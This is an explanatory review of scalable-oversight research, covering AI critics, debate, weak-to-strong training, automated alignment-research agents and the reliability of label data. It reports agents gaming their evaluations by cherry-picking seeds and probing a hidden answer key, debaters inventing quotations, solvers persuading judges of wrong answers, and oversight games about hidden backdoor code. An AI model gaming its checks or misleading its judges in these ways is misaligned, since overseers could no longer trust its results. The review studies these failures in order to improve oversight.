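Writing a critique took a median of about 50 minutes. At $65 an hour, the median advertised rate for evaluating code, the worker would earn about $54, and the total bill would be about $83 if the worker receives 65% of it. The study compared the quality of assisted and unaided reviews but did not time them separately. An assisted reviewer might save time by starting from a draft, or lose it by checking complaints that turn out to be false.

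Another of the study's experiments better shows how much labour was saved. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they found such a problem in 6% of cases. A developer would therefore need about four assisted reviews to find one serious problem, compared with 17 unaided ones.

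If the reviews take equally long, the critic cuts the human time per problem found by three-quarters. Part of the saving comes from people reviewing only the answers the critic had flagged. Some of the 24% may also be convincing false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the assisted labels, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

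#### Seeing the AI's answer first

Reviewers may defer to an AI answer they have already seen. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges, found it hard to help people who already had the output of a system they knew was usually right. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams did worse if the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. Some of their own participants avoided this by asking the assistant for facts and definitions before asking about the question itself. That may protect a judge's independence, but it uses up some of the time the help was meant to save.

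### Why debate might work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method in which two equally matched AI systems argue before a less capable judge. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each system's best strategy is to tell the truth, and the judge can settle questions too hard to answer alone.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge might have to read. Suppose the answer depends on a long calculation made up of simple logical steps, each with two inputs. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts the calculation or names one step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob chose, its two inputs and its result, and checks only that step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least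 one step must be wrong and Bob can name it, but if every step is right, any step he names will pass the check.

For a calculation of s steps, the number of bits (yes-or-no values) that the judge reads is at most:

log₂(s) + 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The judge needs to read 23 bits for a calculation with about a million steps, and 33 for one with about a billion.

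This would save a huge amount of human time, although the saving in the theory is measured in bits rather than minutes. The theory also assumes that the honest debater can always find the error and that the judge never makes a mistake when checking a step. Arguments about law or medicine are harder to split into separate steps, and a person may misjudge even a small part of one.

Debate could fail if false arguments persuade judges better than true ones. A debater trained to win may learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs or fondness for confident language. It may also make an argument so long and complicated that an honest debater knows the conclusion is false but cannot show where the flaw is. Theorists have proposed forms of debate to deal with such obfuscated arguments, but experiments are needed to measure how often these arguments persuade real judges.

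### Early tests of debate

In 2022 experiments, one or two rounds of debate between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on QuALITY's reading-comprehension questions. Khan and colleagues (2024) got a much better result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judge could not see it. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of AI judges from 48% to 76%.

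If unaided people's errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 33 people to reach 88%. Debate would then save labour even if each judgement took many times longer. In practice, the vote might never reach 88%, however many unaided people took part, because a misleading question can lead most of them to make the same mistake.

Much of the gain from debate may have come from the debaters quoting the passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters were partly supplying the judge with evidence. That is useful, but it does not help a judge who has a full proof and cannot follow it.

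*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. Debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. But where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer the question directly. Consultancy is an easier baseline to beat because the single AI may argue for a wrong answer and mislead the judge.

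### People judging debates in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, returned to human judges. Each of 507 participants judged one debate, in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no documents hidden from them. The researchers balanced each group so that about half its members started with a false belief about the general topic.

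Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise with debate is statistically significant. However, the debate group seems to have had only about 90 people, which gives a margin of error of ten points either way, so its final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. The group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, and part of its rise may have been a return to the average.

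Several AI models also answered the same questions before and after reading the debates. The table gives results for models that were not told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
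| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. All of these models did better unaided than people did after a debate, though the comparison is unfair to people because the researchers made sure that many of them began with a false belief. When they instructed half of the AI judges to hold the false belief, the models also started at about 50%, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly. Still, a developer who needed labels on these questions would do better to ask GPT-5.2 than to show people a debate.

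#### The labour behind each verdict

Each side in a debate had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most 600 words, which takes two or three minutes. Carro and colleagues measured accuracy rather than time, but some of their results show where extra human effort helps.

Combining several people's verdicts after the debate helped, though each verdict then takes several people's time. When small groups voted, with confident members' votes weighted more heavily, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate for three to ten minutes did not help, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. For a developer paying several judges by the hour, voting is therefore a better use of their time than discussion.

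A developer could also keep only the verdicts that judges felt sure about. Among judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of all judges. But only 28% of verdicts met that threshold, so the developer would pay for about 3.6 judgements for each one it kept. It would also have few labels for the questions people find hardest, where it needs them most.

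### When a critic helps an AI judge

A debate between AI models with an AI judge needs no human labour for each label. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual logic puzzles to find out when such debates work. A strong model solved each problem, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Unlike in most earlier experiments, neither side had to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

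Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, but not in the other two. In those three, the judge's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions) was 7 to 16 points higher after a debate than after hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few for Elasky and colleagues to tell whether these conditions or differences in the models' general ability explain the results.

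Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If the same is true of people, they could save most of the reading time by reading one short critique instead of a whole debate. The experiment did not test this with human judges.

A critic may be better than the judge at evaluating work. The usual reason for not simply using the critic's verdict is that the critic is the stronger model, and the developer doesn't yet know whether to trust it. The judge's check is useful only if the critic might be wrong or misleading in ways the judge can detect.

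### Training models through debate

Most debate experiments use existing models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model through debate. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved mathematics problems, and another criticised the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

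With the AI judge alone, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell as it learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. Debate with a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level for much longer. Training on automatic checks of the final answer reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and automatic checks.

Debate's gain in peak accuracy is small, but its stability could save human labour. If accuracy collapses late in training, a developer without an answer key needs people to keep checking the model and decide when to stop. Kenton and colleagues did not measure that saving. Debate also used more computing power, partly because only half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems.

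The result depends on strict limits on the critic. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every case by writing at length, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave a critic little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic began inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy.

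Another experiment is relevant to the claim that honesty is easier to defend. The critic learned to classify fixed solutions accurately as right or wrong, but when the researchers rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The ability to classify solutions correctly was evidently not enough to persuade this judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or slow to change.

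Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different model and found that the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for Wells's model, which could solve most of them before training. Both experiments used mathematics problems, which have right or wrong answers, and had no human judges.

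### Widening the gap between overseer and model

An overseer that can supervise today's model may fail with a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast success declines by treating oversight as a game between the overseer and the model and giving each an Elo rating, as in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 100 points below an opponent wins about 36% of the time, falling to 24% at 200 points below and 9% at 400.

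Each model has one rating for general ability and, for each game, separate ratings for its skill at overseeing and at escaping oversight. Its skill in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. The same gap in general ability can therefore put an overseer at a large disadvantage in one game and a small one in another.

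Engels and colleagues used these curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees an even stronger one. They estimated the following success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about hidden identities | 13.5% |
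| Backdoor Code, about harmful code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the overseen models are stronger. These rates come from games between AI models, so they do not show how well a person would do at the same gap or how long each judgement would take. Nested oversight could save a great deal of human labour, because people would need to supervise only the weakest model in the chain. But a failure at any step would leave an untrustworthy model overseeing the next one, and even with debate, the chain would fail almost half the time.

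## Experiments on training strong models from weak or few labels

Critique and debate are ways to improve the labels. A developer can instead leave the labels as they are and rely on the model to generalise from them. The labels may be weak, because the supervisor often gets them wrong, or few, because people label only the cases they can check.

### A small model in place of the human supervisor

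No model in 2023 was far more capable in general than its human supervisors, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used a small language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor and a large one as a stand-in for the superhuman model.

The researchers, at OpenAI, used datasets with known answers. They trained the small model on the correct labels for half of each dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained the large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. To find out what the large model could have achieved, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. The accuracy of this copy is the ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

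performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Because the measure is a ratio, a student with 61.5% accuracy also scores 0.75 if its supervisor is at 60% and the ceiling is 62%.

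The experiment simulates a shortage of good labels but does not save any, because the small supervisor learned from correct labels that the researchers could have used to train the large model directly.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The student models almost always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

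The language tasks came from 22 datasets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Even with very weak supervisors, students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The share rose with student size, which is encouraging if the gap between people and models is going to widen.

In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. Students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was close to them in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less, and some did worse than the same model without any training on puzzles. Results improved when a small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled puzzles for a still larger one. The same approach made little difference on language tasks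 and none on reward modelling.

In reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, the student had to predict which of two answers people preferred, using data that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT. It usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were close in size. Training the student to imitate all the answers in the dataset, preferred or not, before giving it the weak labels added roughly 10–20 percentage points. Stopping the training at the best moment brought the total to 30–40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which a developer with only weak labels would not have.

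#### Letting the student disagree

The largest improvement on language tasks came from an added confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own verdicts. In place of the weak label alone, the student trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × (weak label) + α × (student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1)

If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the student leans towards "no", and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. Training then pushes the student further towards "no" despite the label. The researchers raised α from zero over the first fifth of training so that the student learned the task from the weak labels before its own predictions could outweigh them.

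With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for smaller students. The method also requires a rough estimate of how many answers should be "yes", which the researchers had because they had balanced their datasets. And it strengthens the student's existing predictions, so it works only if the student is usually right when its answers differ from its supervisor's.

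### Why random errors do less harm than shared ones

Suppose the correct answer to 1,000 similar questions is always "yes", but a supervisor labels a random 300 of them "no". Nothing about a question predicts whether its label is wrong, so the student does best by answering "yes" every time. It then gets all 1,000 right, although only 70% of its labels were correct. But if the 300 errors are all on the longest questions, the student can learn to answer "no" to long questions, which would match its labels perfectly and leave it no more accurate than its supervisor.

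On science questions, Burns and colleagues flipped some of the correct labels at random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead built a supervisor of the same accuracy whose errors the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on it. On other datasets, they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and students quickly learned that pattern.

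*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises a theoretical result by Charikar and colleagues that links the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder. For yes-or-no questions, the remainder is twice the number of new mistakes the student makes. For example, a student that improves on its supervisor from 60% to 75% might disagree with it on 25 questions in 100, correcting 20 mistakes and making 5 new ones. The student's error is then the supervisor's 40 mistakes, minus the 25 disagreements, plus a remainder of 10, which gives 25. A developer without correct labels can count the disagreements but cannot tell which are corrections and which are new mistakes. The proofs also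 tend to assume that the student can represent the correct labelling, which may not be true of a hard task.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models. The larger students still copied some errors. In reward modelling, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data.

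If the same holds for human labels, a strong student could filter out annotators' slips and hasty readings. But it could still learn a bias that most annotators share, such as a preference for polished answers, because that bias is a pattern in the labels. Weak-to-strong training would then remove much the same errors as buying more labels would, and leave the shared bias in place.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) gives the example of medical labels biased towards certain groups of patients, where the teacher and the new data may both carry the bias. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student labels most confidently, but this seems unlikely to help if the student has learned the bias with confidence. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that in earlier work, students trained on weak labels still did worse than those trained on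 correct ones. It adds that confidently wrong labels can destabilise learning entirely when the new cases differ from the ones the teacher learned from.

### Where the analogy with human supervisors fails

Language models learn from human writing, so a future model may be very good at predicting what a human judge would say, including when the judge is wrong. The large models in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting small ones. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this objection by adding the supervisor's label to every prompt, so the student could copy it. The average share recovered fell to 0.2% with plain training and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks. The drop supports the objection, and the best reply is that larger students copied fewer errors, though this may hold only for errors made by small models.

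The large models' initial training data may also have included examples of people solving similar tasks. If so, the weak labels only had to bring out an ability the models had already learned from human text. Superhuman abilities would have no such examples and could be harder to bring out. To test this, the researchers used image models that had learned from pictures without any labels, and trained them on labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The stronger of two students reached 64.2%, which recovered 0.42 of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling of 74.9%. Weak supervision can therefore bring out an ability that a model learned without labelled examples in its initial training, at least in image recognition.

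People may also make different kinds of mistakes from small models, and the experiments with artificial errors suggest this could change the result in either direction. Burns and colleagues proposed having third-grade pupils supervise a strong model to see whether the results are similar, but did not run that test.

The tasks were also simpler than real alignment training. The student chose between two options or named one chess move, and the researchers never trained an assistant against the student reward models. Even an accurate reward model can fail through overoptimisation when an assistant is trained against it. The plan behind the work also assumes that, before this training, the large model has no long-term goals that would lead it to deceive its supervisor.

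The researchers presented their methods as proofs of concept, not as something to deploy. They defended the analogy by arguing that anyone can run it on any pair of models and any task, without waiting for superhuman models.

### Labelling only what people can check

In easy-to-hard generalisation, people label only the work they can judge reliably. These labels are correct, but the model has to extend what it learns from them to cases people cannot check.

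The saving could be large, since an attorney's comparison in the earlier price example cost about 300 times as much as an annotator's. Even modest generalisation from the cheap labels would be useful.

Burns and colleagues tested the idea on chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings come from people's attempts to solve them on the website Lichess. They trained models only on puzzles rated below certain cutoffs, ranging from 800 to 1,300. The models also improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. The training did not improve their performance on puzzles rated above 2,000, and sometimes made it slightly worse. Average accuracy still rose, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed this.

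For language tasks, the researchers measured a question's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently answered it correctly. They kept the number of training examples the same and all the labels correct, so only the difficulty varied. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder questions, although large models often did well after training on easy ones alone.

Newer tests give conflicting results on how far the effect reaches. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. Generalisation fell significantly as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder. This was true across model families and sizes, so a larger model may not solve the problem.

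*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found more encouraging results when it trained Qwen models on 802 simpler cases of tasks that require a procedure, such as planning. Every training method except plain imitation of example answers improved performance on harder cases, and reinforcement learning helped most. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the gains were close to zero or negative.

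These results are compatible, because training on easy cases can improve performance on hard ones even if training on hard cases would improve it more. The gain may also depend on whether a hard case is a longer version of an easy one, such as a plan with more steps, or requires something the easy cases don't.

Difficulty mattered less in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), where models trained on grade-school mathematics and models trained on very hard mathematics scored within two points of each other. But a teacher model supplied the training signal, and it may have passed on much of its ability whatever the questions were. Training on a mixture of difficulties generally worked better than either extreme. A developer who can afford only a few expert labels might therefore do better to use some on hard cases than to label only easy ones. The developer would need some labels for hard cases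 anyway, to test whether the model had generalised.

### Confidence-weighted preference optimisation

Weak labels may also reduce the cost of ordinary preference data, which people can judge but must be paid to label. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, started with human labels for 30% of a dataset and used a small model to label the rest.

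They first train the small model, which has 125 million or 500 million parameters, to predict the human labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. It then picks the better answer in each of the remaining pairs. A larger model trains on these choices, with each pair weighted by the small model's confidence:

weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

Here P is the probability the small model gives to its own choice. A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0, so it has no effect on the larger model's training. A difference of 1 between the scores gives a P of 73% and a weight of 0.46, and a difference of 2 gives 88% and 0.76.

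The researchers compared DPO using this method with DPO using human labels for the whole dataset. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answers above those of the same model before preference training.

| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, 30% human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, 30% human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
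| Helpful dialogue | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both kinds of dialogue | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The method with fewer human labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The full dialogue dataset has about 170,000 pairs, so a developer paying $1 a label would save about $119,000. In another test, with the human share cut to 20%, the method scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for full human labels. Each result comes from a single run, so the 0.6-point difference means little.

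Noise in the human labels probably explains how a small model could improve on the people it learned from, even though it predicted their choices only 63–69% of the time. Two people agree on only about 63% of the helpfulness pairs, according to the figure Banerjee and colleagues cite. The small model may avoid repeating many of the individual mistakes, and the weights then reduce the influence of close calls.

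A higher score in the table does not necessarily mean better answers. No person compared the final answers, and the reward model may share the small model's biases. Each score also measures a model's improvement over its own starting point, and the starting points differed. Before preference training, each model learned to imitate the preferred answers, which people had chosen in one case and the small model had chosen in the other.

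Afzali and colleagues also compared their method with training the larger model directly on the human-labelled part of the data, a more useful comparison for a developer who has already bought some labels. Their method did better at every share of human labels they tried. This suggests that the small model's labels add something to the human ones, although the same reward model did the scoring.

### Agents that search for weak-to-strong methods

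Alignment also needs researchers to invent training methods, run them and check the results. Automated alignment researchers are AI agents that do this work, and they may ease the shortage of human researchers, which cheaper labels cannot do.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised a Qwen model with 4 billion, which had to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked in parallel and shared their findings, recovered 97% within five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, including computing.

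Some of the methods they found were simple. One, which recovered 68%, trains the student on the half of the labels that the supervisor is surest about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. A more elaborate method recovered 93%. It rewards the student for giving the same verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped, which requires no labels.

The resulting methods train a student without correct labels, but the search for them needed labels. The agents could send their predictions as often as they liked to a program that held the correct answers and returned the performance gap recovered. This unlimited scoring also inflates the 97%, because the agents could choose whatever happened to suit the test.

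The agents exploited the scoring in other ways too. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden labels. On coding tasks, agents were supposed to judge programs with the supervisor's help, but they wrote tests and ran the programs instead. The researchers had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after each fix.

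Testing the methods in other settings is a better check. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the signal they got from the base model was not clear enough.

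People had chosen the problem, built the tests, removed shortcuts from the data and suggested a different research direction to each agent, which made the search faster and more successful. They also had to understand the results, though Wen and colleagues say this took far less time than coming up with the ideas would have.

### Agents against 28 human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models: agreeing with a user's false belief, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in data, seeking power, lying, making claims a source does not support, social bias, violating privacy, gaming a measure of success and hiding uncertainty.

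Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed had about 30 minutes of training time on one processor. The rules banned training data from a stronger model, and most methods trained the target model on its own answers instead.

The researchers scored each method on three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean. Closing 40%, 40% and 10% of the distance gives a score of about 25%, and leaving any one benchmark unimproved gives zero, so a method could not succeed by improving on a single benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

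The best methods reduced all ten failures on another benchmark that the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also improved almost every result in Petri, an automated audit that uses conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150.

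The researchers paid people $150 an hour and estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the processors. Eight hours of a person's time cost $1,200, and five agents running for 48 hours cost $960. The saving is less clear in the weak-to-strong study. At $150 an hour, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, close to what the agents cost, although the agents made much more progress.

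Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results, and neither did giving five agents different human ideas. This conflicts with Wen and colleagues' finding that distinct directions helped. In the newer study, all the agents first read a shared survey of earlier research, so even those not given a human idea to start from had read about some.

A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly for rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported.

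#### The work that remained

People still had to decide which failures mattered and to choose and validate the benchmarks. The agents need a benchmark to improve against, so a failure that is new, rare or hard to recognise requires human labour before they can start. Chen and colleagues think the next step is also for human researchers, who would refine the methods that the agents find.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of tasks where people can't easily tell good work from bad. Agents could then produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The benchmark experiments don't test this, because they deliberately use problems with a clear score.

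Chen and colleagues also had a slightly weaker model improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The amount of data is hard to compare with the more than 1.4 million human comparisons Meta needed for Llama 2. The early version of Opus had already had some alignment training, Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on the same audit that measured its success, and Meta's labels had to cover far more than ten failures.

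## Measurement studies: the errors of human and AI judges

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels have a lot of noise and little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. According to *Synthetic Data*, Manning's page for a chapter of Lambert's book, this makes AI feedback easier to start with but prone to systematic side effects. If the rule is right, a developer can fix human labels by buying more of them, but cannot fix AI labels that way. Measurements support the claim about noise better than the claim about bias, because people's errors can also be systematic and some AI judges show almost none of the best-known biases.

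### How often people agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and agreement on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data was 63%. People agree more often when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), two graduate-level annotators checked a model's answers to questions about videos against the correct answers. They agreed on 85% of items in one dataset and 86% in another.

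Some of this agreement is luck, since two people who guess between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ahmad's annotators had a κ of 0.69. If each answer is equally likely to win, 73% agreement gives a κ of 0.46 and 63% gives 0.26.

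The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes differences between annotators to causes including their instructions, culture, expertise and fatigue, and the design of the labelling interface. Many disagreements reflect different preferences rather than errors. If one user wants a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long, averaging their labels produces a compromise that may suit neither.

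Other human errors are consistent. The textbook lists a preference for longer answers, which look more helpful, and for fluent but wrong ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be chosen in existing preference data, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one.

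Human labels can also contain AI errors if annotators use a chatbot to do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of the crowdworkers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. Annotators may be less tempted to do this for preference labels, because choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary. But if a developer pays $1 for a human label and receives a chatbot's choice, the label has the AI judge's bias and costs a hundred times as much as an AI label.

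### Labels without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue in *Position* that some annotators may have no preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. Both use scales up to 100. They paired similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673. On different occasions, one annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model offers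 to help. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm, and a reworded version 0.

For 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM, the annotator had rated exactly the same prompt and answer more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by likely cause:

- In 25 cases the content, such as a greeting, gave no basis for a preference.
- In 14 cases the annotator seems to have formed a preference on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
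- Four cases looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

These shares cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not show that most preference labels are meaningless. For PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, 71% of ratings were within 15 points of each other. A score out of 100 may also be harder to repeat than a choice between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

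In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, so this kind of inconsistency is not just random noise. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that human data has little bias. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, because someone who gives almost every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also unclear whether the consistent annotators were right about harm, or whether a reward model trained on their labels would be better.

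The low-bias half of the rule is hard to test because most studies define the correct label as the one that most people chose. When most people make the same error, these studies count it as correct and mark an AI judge wrong for avoiding it.

### Repeatable verdicts

AI judges are less noisy than people in that they usually give the same verdict when shown the same comparison again. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models with random variation switched off, and measured repeatability by giving a judge the same comparison three to five times. Repeatability depends partly on the models' settings. The paper cites earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts with random variation off, but as few as 70% with it turned up.

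A judge can be repeatable and still be bad. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict whenever a question was repeated, but it would be useless. Two widely used models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeatability scores above 0.95 and the strongest preferences for answers in one position.

### Order bias

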